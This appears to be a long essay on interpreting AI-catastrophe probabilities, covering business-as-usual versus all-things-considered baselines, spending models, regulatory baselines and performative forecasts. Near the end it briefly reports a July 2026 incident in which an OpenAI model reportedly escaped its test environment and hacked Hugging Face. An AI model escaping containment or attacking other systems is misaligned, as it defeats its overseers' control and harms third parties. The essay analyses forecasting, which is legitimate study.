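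Calculating the overall probability of catastrophe requires the probability of each possible response and the risk under that response. The Forecasting Research Institute published a probability that governments would restrict a model's release, but no estimate of the probability of catastrophe with and without the restriction. Saeri and colleagues collected estimates of the risk with and without mitigations, but not of how likely the mitigations were. Multiplying one survey's figures by the other's would not give the overall probability, because restricting a single model is very different from a general effort to reduce AI risks, and the two surveys define catastrophe differently.

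Some forecasts about narrower dangers depend on specific policies. According to Longterm Wiki, a Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risks from AI found that measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and building safeguards into AI models could bring the risk almost back to its level before AI raised it. This forecast is easier to use than one about "mitigations" in general because it names the measures, so a government that adopted DNA screening would know it had carried out part of the package.

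Forecasters and AI specialists came closer to covering a whole chain of events at a two-day workshop held by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in 2023. Some of their questions asked how likely a policy response was, such as limits on computing power, with and without a warning incident. Others asked how likely a later development was, such as AI that improves itself, with and without the policy. Combining the answers would give an estimate of how much a warning incident changes the chance of the later development through its effect on policy. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a forecaster would also need the probability of catastrophe given that development.

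### A test of the wording

None of these surveys randomly assigned experts to different assumptions, and no other study appears to have done so. Nobody therefore knows whether experts given no assumption answer more like those told to assume business as usual or those told to account for all the ways they expect people to respond to the risk.

An experiment could randomly assign experts to three groups and ask them all for the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date. The first group would get no assumption about how people respond to the risk. The second would assume that safety efforts stay at their present level, and the third would account for everything they expect people to do. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Each expert would see only one version, so none would feel obliged to give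 a lower probability for a second scenario.

Afterwards, the organisers could ask the first group what they had assumed. If most said they had included the expected response, but their answers matched those of the business-as-usual group, the survey would show that people judge their own baseline poorly. The experiment would need a large sample, because experts' estimates of AI risk vary so widely that a few extreme answers can move a small group's average. Bensinger's 44 respondents would have left about 15 people in each group, while a survey the size of AI Impacts' could put more than 900 in each.

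## Which probability does each argument about action need?

The forecaster in the treaty example put the chance of catastrophe at 30% without a treaty, 10% with one, and 20% overall. Decisions about whether to sign the treaty, give money to a campaign for it, or save for retirement each depend on a particular number, and people arguing about them could quote the wrong one. The forecaster may have to calculate the right number from these three.

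| Claim | What it depends on | In the treaty example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should sign the treaty | The risk without it minus the risk with it | 30% − 10% = 20 points |
| The campaign for the treaty deserves more money | The marginal effect of the money, given what everyone else will do | 0.4 points, if the money raises the chance of a treaty from 50% to 52% |
| A family should allow for catastrophe in its plans | The overall probability | 20% |
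| It is acceptable to build the technology | The risk under the plan that developers will actually follow | 30% with no treaty, 10% with one |
| AI is a bigger danger than pandemics | Both risks on the same baseline | 30% or 20%, depending on the baseline for pandemics |

A 30% probability of catastrophe isn't enough by itself to justify signing the treaty, because a treaty that lowered it to 29% might not be worth its drawbacks. The 20-point difference must also come from comparing the same futures with and without the treaty.

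A donor needs to know how much the donation itself would lower the risk. The treaty would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, but the donation makes the treaty only 2 percentage points more likely, so it lowers the risk by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. If governments were certain to sign anyway, the donation would not lower the risk, however effective the treaty was.

A couple deciding how much to save can't choose what governments do, so they should use the 20%. Using the 30% would mean assuming the negotiations will fail. If they can wait until the negotiations end, they will then need the 30% if the negotiations failed or the 10% if they succeeded. They also need to know when the catastrophe might happen, because a catastrophe 80 years from now would hardly affect their retirement.

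Developers who expect to race can't defend their work with the 10%, which assumes restraint that nobody has agreed to. They may reply that if they stopped, less careful rivals would build the technology instead. Suppose the risk is 30% if a company joins the race and 31% if it leaves the race to its rivals. By taking part, the company lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is a reason for it to continue. But a government deciding whether to let any company continue has to judge whether a 30% risk is acceptable, and the one-point reduction doesn't show that it is.

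Comparing one danger's business-as-usual probability with another's overall probability can reverse their ranking. Suppose the risk from AI is 12% if efforts stay as they are and 4% overall, while the risk from pandemics is 8% if efforts stay as they are and 6% overall. AI is the greater danger under business as usual, but pandemics are the greater danger overall. Comparing AI's 12% with the 6% for pandemics would make AI seem twice as dangerous, while comparing AI's 4% with the 8% for pandemics would make it seem half as dangerous. Ord's list avoids this problem by using overall figures throughout. A donor deciding where to give needs more than a consistent ranking, though, since the largest danger may be the hardest to reduce.

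### How other people's effort changes the value of more

Suppose the risk depends on the total effort that everyone puts into safety, E, in this way:

risk = 0.30 × e^(−E)

The risk is 30% if nobody does anything, and each unit of effort divides it by e (about 2.718). A donor can pay for a further 0.1 units.

| Effort by others | Risk without the donor | Risk with the donor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
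| 0 units | 30.00% | 27.15% | 2.85 points |
| 1 unit | 11.04% | 9.99% | 1.05 points |
| 2 units | 4.06% | 3.67% | 0.39 points |

The donor removes about 2.9 points of risk when nobody else acts, but only about 1.1 points when others supply one unit. Such diminishing returns would occur if, for example, researchers solved the easiest problems first.

In each row, the donor removes about 9.5% of the risk that remains after the others have contributed. A donor who expected others to supply one unit, but calculated 9.5% of the business-as-usual risk of 30%, would overstate their own effect almost threefold.

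If others are equally likely to supply nothing or two units, the donor can expect to remove 1.62 percentage points of risk, the average of 2.85 and 0.39. That is 9.5% of the overall risk before the donation, 17.03%. The donor can therefore start from the overall probability, provided that it excludes the donation and that the donation removes the same proportion of the risk in every future. For a project that helps only if others do nothing, the donor would have to start from the risk in the futures where they do nothing.

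Other responses work only if enough people take part. A ban on the largest AI training runs may achieve little if one country with plenty of chips ignores it. Suppose the risk stays at 30% until total effort reaches one unit, then drops to 10%. The donor's 0.1 units cut the risk by 20 percentage points if others supply 0.95 units, but achieve nothing if others supply only half a unit or have already supplied a full one. If the donation has a 15% chance of bringing the total to one unit, it cuts the risk by an expected 3 points.

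Someone who assumes that nobody else will act will therefore overestimate the donation's value when returns diminish, and think it worthless when there is a threshold.

### Two mistakes

A forecaster might put the risk at 60% if safety efforts stay as they are and 3% under strict regulation, and be 95% sure that governments will regulate strictly. The overall probability is then 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 3% = 5.85%, or about 6%.

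A minister who sees only the overall figure of 6% might decide that strict regulation is unnecessary and cancel it, which would raise the risk to 60%. The overall figure is low because the forecaster expects the regulation. It could be just as low if the technology were fairly safe and regulation made no difference, so the minister needs to know the risk without regulation before deciding whether to cancel it.

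A journalist who sees only the forecaster's 60% business-as-usual probability might report that catastrophe is more likely than not, even though the forecaster's all-things-considered probability is 6%. The 60% is a good reason to regulate, but it gives the journalist's readers little reason to stop saving for retirement, because that decision depends on the all-things-considered probability.

A high overall probability doesn't show that regulation would help, either. If strict regulation lowered the risk only from 60% to 58%, governments might do better to try something else, even though the overall risk would be very high.

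### How much should society spend?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the risk of extinction "with zero mitigation effort", a stricter baseline than Ord's business as usual. In his model, the risk falls as people spend more on reducing it:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, α is how effective the spending is, and N people each spend x. This is the same curve as in the donor example, except that no amount of money can remove the remaining share of the risk.

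In Jones's main case, the risk with no spending is 1%, and it comes once, after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones values an American life at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do, so a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. Even if it places no value on future generations, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

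Spending also has diminishing returns in the model. On Jones's figures, the first 1% of GDP removes about 0.033 percentage points of risk, while a further 1% on top of the recommended 15.8% would remove about 0.011 points. In the model, society should stop spending when the safety bought by the next dollar is worth less than a dollar. The stopping point therefore depends on marginal effects, but calculating it also requires the zero-effort risk, which is the starting point of the curve relating risk to spending.

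Estimates of that risk are hard to find. Jones cites the AI Impacts survey, whose median answers were 5% or 10% depending on the question, and chooses 1% as a cautious value. But any researchers who allowed for expected efforts to reduce the risk gave a number lower than their zero-effort risk, and using such a number would make the recommended spending too low. If 1% were the probability after allowing for those efforts, and the risk without them were 2%, the recommended spending would be 23.2% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

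Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the zero-effort risk between 0% and 2% along with the other uncertain values. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of all runs, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, recommended spending falls to zero if the money is a fifth as effective, even though the zero-effort risk is still 1%.

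Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, rely more directly on the difference that spending makes. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to get a 17% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% per decade. The first two estimates are for existential catastrophes, but the third is for nuclear war, which could kill billions without being one.

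Their conclusion doesn't depend much on the 17%. They propose measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear agreements and AI safety research, that would together cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that these measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend this estimate, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and argue that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

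They then work out what the reduction is worth:

- A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill an American with a probability of 5/9, so lowering its chance by 0.1 points saves an average of about 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value in the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, and its value shrinks by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

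The measures pass the test even on these cautious assumptions. If Ord's overall figures already allow for some chance that governments will adopt the measures, the 17% isn't the risk without them. But the argument would still work, because it depends only on the difference in risk between adopting the measures and not adopting them.

Shulman and Thornley also imagine a project that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by the same 0.1 points. The benefit to the United States would be $646 billion, so the project is too expensive for it alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill. If the project only helps once completed, this is another case with a threshold. An American contribution of $500 billion would lower the risk only if other countries paid the rest.

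### How much risk is acceptable?

In slides, Jones (2025) also considers whether society should develop AI at all if it would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. Jones finds that the answer depends heavily on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. With log utility, where doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If the benefit of each doubling shrinks as they get richer, the limit falls to 2% or less. In that case, the limit rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because people who might otherwise die of cancer have more to gain.

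*The Economics of p(doom)* contains a similar calculation, in which economic growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year if AI takes over the economy's main decisions. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for everyone's benefit should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, assuming fairly cautious preferences and a 3% annual discount on future wellbeing. With log utility instead, the planner would accept a risk of about 45%.

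Growiec and Prettner compare their limits with the figures in public p(doom) lists. But those figures usually allow for the possibility that nobody builds the technology, whereas the 0.28% limit applies once an AI takeover happens. "Takeover" here includes people willingly handing decisions to AI, and a takeover may go well. The faster growth also comes only after a takeover, so a planner weighing that growth against extinction needs the probability of extinction given a takeover.

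In one illustration, Growiec and Prettner match an estimate of 0.38% by superforecasters by supposing a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 10% chance that it then takes over, and a 19% chance of doom after a takeover (0.20 × 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.0038). They invented these three probabilities and don't attribute them to the superforecasters. The planner should use the 19%, of which 10 points are a risk of immediate doom. That risk is far above the limit of 0.28%, while the 0.38% is only slightly above it.

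Growiec and Prettner ask separately how much society should pay if nobody can stop AI development. Even with log utility, the planner in their model would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Since the world spends almost nothing on AI safety by comparison, they conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". But the 87.5% is the value of removing the entire risk, and doesn't show how much risk the next billion dollars would remove. A funder would still need to estimate how effectively spending reduces risk, as in Jones's model, where the best level of spending can be zero if effectiveness is poor.

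### The "no action" baseline in government rules

US agencies face a similar choice of baseline whenever they propose a regulation. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) tells them to weigh a rule's costs and benefits against alternatives, "including the alternative of not regulating". Circular A-4 contains the detailed instructions. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, but Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14192*, told OMB to revoke that revision and restore the 2003 version. Circular A-94 covers programmes that spend public money, such as research grants. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), restored its 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

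Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an agency compares a proposed rule with its best forecast of the world without that rule. The forecast includes other changes the agency expects, such as new technology and other regulations. "No action" therefore means no action by this agency on this proposal, while everyone else acts as expected.

Suppose an agency is considering compulsory safety tests for new AI models. It estimates that the tests would prevent ten serious accidents if no company tested its models voluntarily. But it expects companies to run equally good tests on their own, which would prevent six of the ten. The agency should therefore count only the other four as the rule's benefit. A business-as-usual figure that ruled out any new voluntary testing would make the rule look more than twice as useful as it is.

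An agency can also make the opposite mistake and include the proposal in the baseline. *N. Carolina Wildlife v. N. Carolina Dep't Transp* (2012) concerned a planned toll road near Charlotte. In their environmental review, the agencies compared building the road with a "no build" alternative, included, they said, "to provide a baseline for comparison". But the population and job forecasts behind the "no build" alternative assumed that the road existed, so the road seemed to cause very little extra development. The appeals court ruled that the agencies had given the public false information, and overturned a lower court's decision in their favour.

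Using an all-things-considered probability as the risk without a treaty repeats the road planners' mistake. In the treaty example, the overall 20% already includes an even chance of a treaty, so subtracting the 10% risk with a treaty from it would give a benefit of 10 percentage points, half the true figure.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think governments should base policy on any of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify one. A forecaster could count past cases, but there are none. A forecaster could also use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at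 judging the chance of something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They don't conclude that governments should do nothing. They recommend policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

Choosing the right kind of probability doesn't answer this objection. If the forecaster in the treaty example has overestimated every risk by a factor of three, the 30% and 10% should be 10% and about 3%, and the treaty's benefit falls from 20 percentage points to about 7. The overall figure has a further weakness because it depends on a guess about whether governments will sign.

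One reader of the essay raised a different difficulty, which is that governments need a causal estimate to choose a policy, meaning an estimate of what the policy would change, and it is unclear how p(doom) provides one. With asteroids, the reader noted, we can ask how likely an impact is if nobody intervenes. If we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the overall risk would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect it.

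Leaving out human activity removes AI risk, because people build the technology. Forecasters can't realistically hold safety work constant either, because companies do some of it just to sell their products. The reader saw no hope of finding a well-defined baseline without mitigation and concluded that the probabilities were useless.

The lack of such a baseline is a problem for models like Jones's, which start from zero effort. But a government deciding on one policy doesn't need to imagine a world without any safety work. Like an agency following Circular A-4, it can compare the futures it expects with and without the policy.

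The government may not need a precise estimate of the difference, either. It can calculate how much the policy would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost, and ask whether a reduction that large is plausible. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They cautiously value a reduction of 0.1 percentage points at $646 billion, so this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Two people could agree that it would lower the risk by at least that much even if one put the total risk at 2% and the other at 40%.

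The method is less useful for expensive policies. A restriction on AI that cost the United States $3 trillion would have to lower the risk by almost half a percentage point to be justified. Anyone who thought the total risk was below that would have to reject the restriction, however effective it was, so the decision would again depend on the disputed probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing for policies like this.

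The calculation also assumes that the policy wouldn't increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictive policies probably would. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. Saying that a policy makes catastrophe more likely is a causal estimate, even without a number, and the policy's supporters have to make one too. Without asking anyone for a p(doom), both sides could gather evidence on parts of the question, such as whether safety tests catch dangerous faults before release or whether developers respond to restrictions by moving abroad.

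## Should estimators count their own efforts and the effect of their forecast?

Many people who publish probabilities of AI catastrophe also work on preventing one. If they leave that work out, they overstate the risk, because the work will probably help a little. If they count it, the lower figure can make the work seem unnecessary, just as a low overall probability could lead a minister to cancel the regulation that keeps it low.

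Whether a single researcher counts their own work hardly changes their estimate. Suppose that 5,000 people work on AI safety, that the overall risk of extinction is 20%, and that each person's work lowers it by 0.001 percentage points. A researcher who leaves out their own work would estimate 20.001%. The work may still be well worth doing, since a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 lives saved on average. And if all 5,000 researchers stopped because they thought such a small contribution didn't matter, the risk would rise to about 25%, assuming the contributions add up.

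An AI company's chief executive can get very different estimates depending on whether she counts her own efforts. Suppose the risk is 30% if the leading company races and 18% if it uses its lead to work on safety, and its chief executive thinks she has a 75% chance of choosing safety. Her estimate is 21% if she takes into account how likely she is to make each choice (0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 30) and 30% if she assumes that the company races.

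A head of government may have even more influence. Suppose every other government in the treaty example has signed, so the treaty now depends on one president. The risk is 10% if she signs and 30% if she refuses. An outside forecaster who thinks she is 50% likely to sign can put the overall risk at 20%. Philosophers disagree about whether the president can likewise assign a probability to her own choice while she is still making it.

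### Can people predict a decision they are still making?

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought that estimators can't count their own efforts. Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts a person is choosing between. Levi's view became known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Part of their case concerns betting, which philosophers often use to measure people's confidence. Suppose someone offers the president a ticket that pays $100 if she signs. Signing guarantees her the $100, so the amount she would pay for the ticket depends on whether she wants to sign and doesn't measure how likely she thinks she is to sign. Levi also argued that a person who knows which option she judges best, and is certain to choose it, has no other option left to consider and so is no longer deliberating.

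The probability would also be useless to the president. She decides by comparing the 10% risk if she signs with the 30% risk if she refuses, and that comparison doesn't depend on how likely she is to sign.

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, replied in 2002 that Levi relied on a flawed way of measuring belief. The president may have some degree of confidence that she will sign even if bets can't measure it. Joyce agreed that beliefs about one's own acts don't help to justify those acts, but he thought people need such beliefs to decide. On his account, these beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling, because becoming confident that she will sign is part of how the president settles on signing.

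Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments about betting and uselessness in the same year and also thought they were weaker than they looked. Alan Hájek rejected the thesis outright in his 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Ordinary speech seems to support Hájek, since people often say things like "I'll probably take the job, but I haven't decided". And if an aide who has known the president for years thinks there is an 80% chance that the president will sign, it would be odd if the president were the only person who couldn't agree.

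If Levi and Spohn are right, the president has no all-things-considered probability of catastrophe until she decides. She can only say that the risk is 10% if she signs and 30% if she doesn't. The aide can give an overall figure of 14% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30). If Joyce and Hájek are right, the president can give the 14% too, but she still shouldn't use it to decide whether to sign.

The dispute therefore makes no difference to what she should do, and it affects fewer published estimates than one might expect. Levi and Spohn object only to people assigning probabilities to acts they are still deciding on. A researcher who has already committed to a five-year project can count it like any other expected response. Someone who is still deciding can give a separate probability for each option, which both sides accept.

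### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even an estimator with no decisions left to make may change the risk by publishing an estimate, because people react to it. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can sometimes influence events and still be right.

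To see how, suppose that a more alarming forecast makes people do more about AI risk. If someone publishes a probability p, the true risk becomes:

risk = 0.40 − 0.30p

The 40% is the risk if the forecast causes no alarm. A forecaster who publishes 40% as the overall probability will be wrong, because people react and the risk falls to 0.40 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 28%. Publishing 28% instead causes less alarm, so the risk is 31.6%. If the forecaster keeps correcting the forecast in this way, the results are:

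| Published forecast | Risk once people react |
|---|---|
| 40% | 28% |
| 28% | 31.6% |
| 31.6% | 30.5% |
| 30.5% | 30.8% |

The forecaster can find the correct number directly by requiring the forecast to equal the risk that it produces:

p = 0.40 − 0.30p

1.30p = 0.40

p ≈ 0.308

About 31% is the only forecast that stays accurate after people have read it, which makes it a fixed point. The forecast is mildly self-defeating because publishing it lowers the risk from 40% to about 31%, but the forecaster has already allowed for that fall.

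At least one fixed point must exist if the risk changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of 0% can't be above the true risk, and a forecast of 100% can't be below it. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must therefore equal the true risk at some point. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general version of this argument.

Computer scientists now study the same problem in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. The bank charges applicants who seem risky a high interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. A prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. The bank can retrain its model on the new results, but the new model changes the interest rates again.

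Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model doesn't have an outsized effect on people's behaviour. The forecasts in the table above converge for a similar reason. Each extra point in the forecast lowers the risk by only 0.3 points, so each correction leaves an error less than a third as large as the one before.

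If people reacted more strongly, each correction would increase the error. Suppose the true risk were 0.90 − 1.2p. Publishing 40% would produce a risk of 42%, publishing 42% would produce 39.6%, and publishing 39.6% would produce 42.5%. A fixed point still exists, at about 40.9%, but the forecaster would have to calculate it because trial and error wouldn't reach it. Nobody can use trial and error on an existential catastrophe anyway, so a forecaster has to work out in advance how people will react.

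### When no forecast can be right

Some reactions leave no fixed point. Suppose that people act only if the published forecast is at least 25%, and that acting cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. Any forecast of 25% or more is too high, because people act and the risk falls to 10%. Any forecast below 25% is too low, because nobody acts and the risk stays at 40%. The argument for a fixed point fails here because the risk jumps from 40% to 10% at the threshold, without passing through the values in between.

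Perdomo shows that forecasters can get around such jumps by adding some randomness to their forecasts. In this example, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish 25% for heads and 24.9% for tails. People would act half the time, so the average risk would be 25%, very close to both published numbers. The forecasts would be accurate as a group, but catastrophe would follow 40% of the forecasts of 24.9%. The forecaster also needs many similar cases to learn how people react, which a bank has but a forecaster of human extinction lacks.

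The coin is also a bad idea because it keeps the average risk at 25%. A forecaster who always published 25% would be wrong every time but would keep the risk at 10%. Perdomo warns that accurate forecasts are often undesirable when the forecast affects what happens. Such forecasts can match the results on average and still explain none of the differences between cases.

Doctors would readily accept being wrong in this way. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, the purpose of predicting an illness is often to prevent it. A doctor who warns a patient about a likely heart attack hopes the patient will change their habits and avoid it.

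This tempts forecasters to exaggerate. In the first example, publishing 100% would reduce the risk to 10%, while publishing the honest 31% would leave it at 31%. But the formula holds only if people believe what they read. A forecaster who says 100% every year will eventually lose people's trust, and then even a well-founded warning will have little effect.

The forecaster in the threshold example can instead publish two conditional probabilities, 40% if people don't act and 10% if they do. Both remain correct whatever readers decide, because their reaction changes only which condition is met. Readers who see the 40% have the same reason to act as before. An overall probability would still have to take their reaction into account.

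A forecast can also make itself come true. Suppose AI companies keep an agreement to slow down if the published risk is below 50%, which makes the true risk 20%. If the published risk is 50% or above, each company expects the others to cheat, so they all race and the true risk is 60%. Forecasts of 20% and 60% would then both be correct if published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data they produce never challenge them. A forecaster who published 60% would see the companies racing and find no reason to revise the forecast, even though publishing 20% would have lowered the risk to 20%.

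### AI 2027 and AI 2040

Kokotajlo's group has published both a forecast, *AI 2027*, and a recommendation. In the text of the forecast Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group calls the scenario its "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI, and Kokotajlo hopes it will be close enough to reality to "help us all prepare for what's ahead". He told a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that the group chose the continuation that seemed most likely at each step.

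*AI 2027* doesn't assume business as usual, because people in the story respond to what happens. At one point, the president receives a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising the leading AI company, and decides to add only some security requirements. Like an all-things-considered probability, the story includes the expected response, but it follows one likely path instead of averaging over all of them.

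The group also wanted the forecast to influence people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said it was important for the world to see what many researchers at AI companies expected to build. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. Its two endings are human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. If readers like Vance prevented both, *AI 2027* would be a self-defeating forecast, inaccurate but very useful.

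The recommendation was *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is deliberately a bit optimistic about the government's choices and assumes that the government does what his group advises. He wanted to test the advice by working out its consequences year by year, since many plans turn out to have serious flaws when people examine them closely. The group does make a modest claim about the plan's likelihood, calling it "plausible enough to aim for" in the AI Futures Project announcement.

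According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo gave several reasons for publishing such a scenario, and the one Alexander remembered best was that it is "supposed to be a floor". If a politician proposes a ban on data centres, for example, voters can ask whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A, even if they don't know how likely either policy is.

A columnist at Semafor thought a more optimistic message about prosperity might persuade more people than fear had. Kokotajlo answered that his group's goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He expected to annoy a lot of people "due to clumsy framing", and hoped someone more skilled would turn the ideas into a more inspiring plan.

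The group soon changed its view of what governments would do. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August 2026, the host, Kevin Frazier, said Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the default race, from 30% to 20%. Frazier linked the change to a July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. If the plans cover every possibility, most of the 10 percentage points taken from Plan D must have gone to plans other than A.

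Kokotajlo mentioned another encouraging event, a petition that about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed after *AI 2040* came out. It said that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. Neither he nor Frazier claimed that the scenario had caused the petition. But if the group expects its publications to make Plan A more likely, its estimate of the plan's chances should include that effect.

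The scenario could also have made the plan less likely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the group's constant discussion of a race with China may reinforce the idea that there is one. If officials then become more convinced that they have to race, talking about a race helps to cause one. Kokotajlo said the group had framed it this way because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. He conceded that Ngo might be right, and that it might have been better to say that nobody can win such a race, because whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it.

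### Does p(doom) treat the outcome as fixed?

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls the probability of doom a "badly misleading" concept because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. He takes the danger seriously, and thinks some choices would make doom almost inevitable within decades while others would make it extremely unlikely. The term began to frustrate him when he routinely heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions had no effect.

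He calls p(doom) a "conceptual hazard", meaning that merely using the idea can lead people into mistakes. He thinks it serves mainly as marketing, because a high or low number from a respected person makes others stop and wonder why.

Nielsen's suspicion of fatalism comes partly from experience. He grew up expecting nuclear war and worrying about overpopulation and the ozone layer. He later noticed that many of the worst predictions hadn't come true, in some cases because people had largely dealt with the problem, as with the Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer. He concluded that pessimists easily mistake not knowing a solution for there being none.

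But a probability can depend on people's choices without treating those choices as fixed. The president's aide gives 14% because the president's decision matters so much. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a real estimate of this kind. It puts p(doom) at around 80% and says that most of the remaining 20% comes from the possibility that the US government will stop anyone on Earth from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

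The same post also defends asking AI company employees for their p(doom). If someone working on AI capabilities says "less than 1%", the author assumes they probably don't know the arguments and explains the danger to them. If they say 80%, the author can skip the explanation and discuss what a person in their position should do. The author agrees that p(doom) has many bad properties and wouldn't try to spread the term, but finds it useful for starting conversations about people's reasons.

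This answers the claim that the concept itself is fatalistic, but Nielsen's complaint about how people use it is still reasonable. Talking as though the outcome were fixed does little harm to most people's estimates, because they can barely change the risk. But when the chief executive of an AI company says "my p(doom) is 21%" as though she had no influence over it, she is partly predicting her own behaviour. She would tell her listeners more by adding that the risk is 30% if her company races and 18% if it doesn't.

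In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) still rejects the fatalistic idea that technology follows a nearly inevitable course, arguing that there are far too many possible technologies for people ever to invent most of them. Which ones they invent, and how safely, depends partly on their ideas and institutions.

Nielsen also tells the story of Joseph Rotblat, the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project once it was clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. Rotblat knew that his leaving wouldn't change whether the Allies built or used one. In the 1950s he co-founded the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which Nielsen credits with helping to bring about the treaties that limited nuclear weapons. On the day he left, Rotblat would probably have estimated his own effect on the risk of nuclear war at almost nothing.

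## When the risk is said to rise or fall, which figure has moved?

A forecaster who says the risk from AI has risen may have learned that the technology is more dangerous than they thought, or that governments are less likely to respond. Either discovery raises the all-things-considered probability of catastrophe, but only the first necessarily raises the business-as-usual probability. Readers can tell which has happened if the forecaster publishes the risk under each response and the probability of each response, both before and after the change.

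### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose the forecaster from the treaty example looks at the numbers again after a year. The risk was 10% with a treaty and 30% without one, and a treaty had a 50% chance, so the overall probability was 20%. Researchers have since found that AI is harder to control than expected, and the forecaster raises the two risks to 15% and 40%. But the negotiations have gone well, and a treaty now has a 70% chance:

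P(C) = 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.105 + 0.12 = 0.225

The overall probability has risen by only 2.5 percentage points, although a lot has happened. To see how much each development contributed, the forecaster can multiply every change in risk by the average of the old and new chances of that response, and every change in chance by the average of the old and new risks:

change in P(C) = Σ average P(Rᵢ) × change in P(C given Rᵢ) + Σ average P(C given Rᵢ) × change in P(Rᵢ)

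- Changed risks: 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 10 = 7 points
- Changed chances: 12.5 × 0.20 − 35 × 0.20 = −4.5 points

The technical news added 7 points and the diplomatic news took away 4.5, for a net rise of 2.5 points. The two parts add up exactly because they are calculated from averages of the two years' values. If the forecaster used only last year's values, the parts would be 7.5 and −4, for a total of 3.5 points. That total is too high because it ignores that a likelier treaty reduces the effect of the increase in the no-treaty risk.

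### Actions and evidence

Ord drew a related distinction in his 2024 reassessment of *The Precipice*. Sometimes people make risks lower or higher, and "sometimes we've discovered that they always were". Both have happened with climate change.

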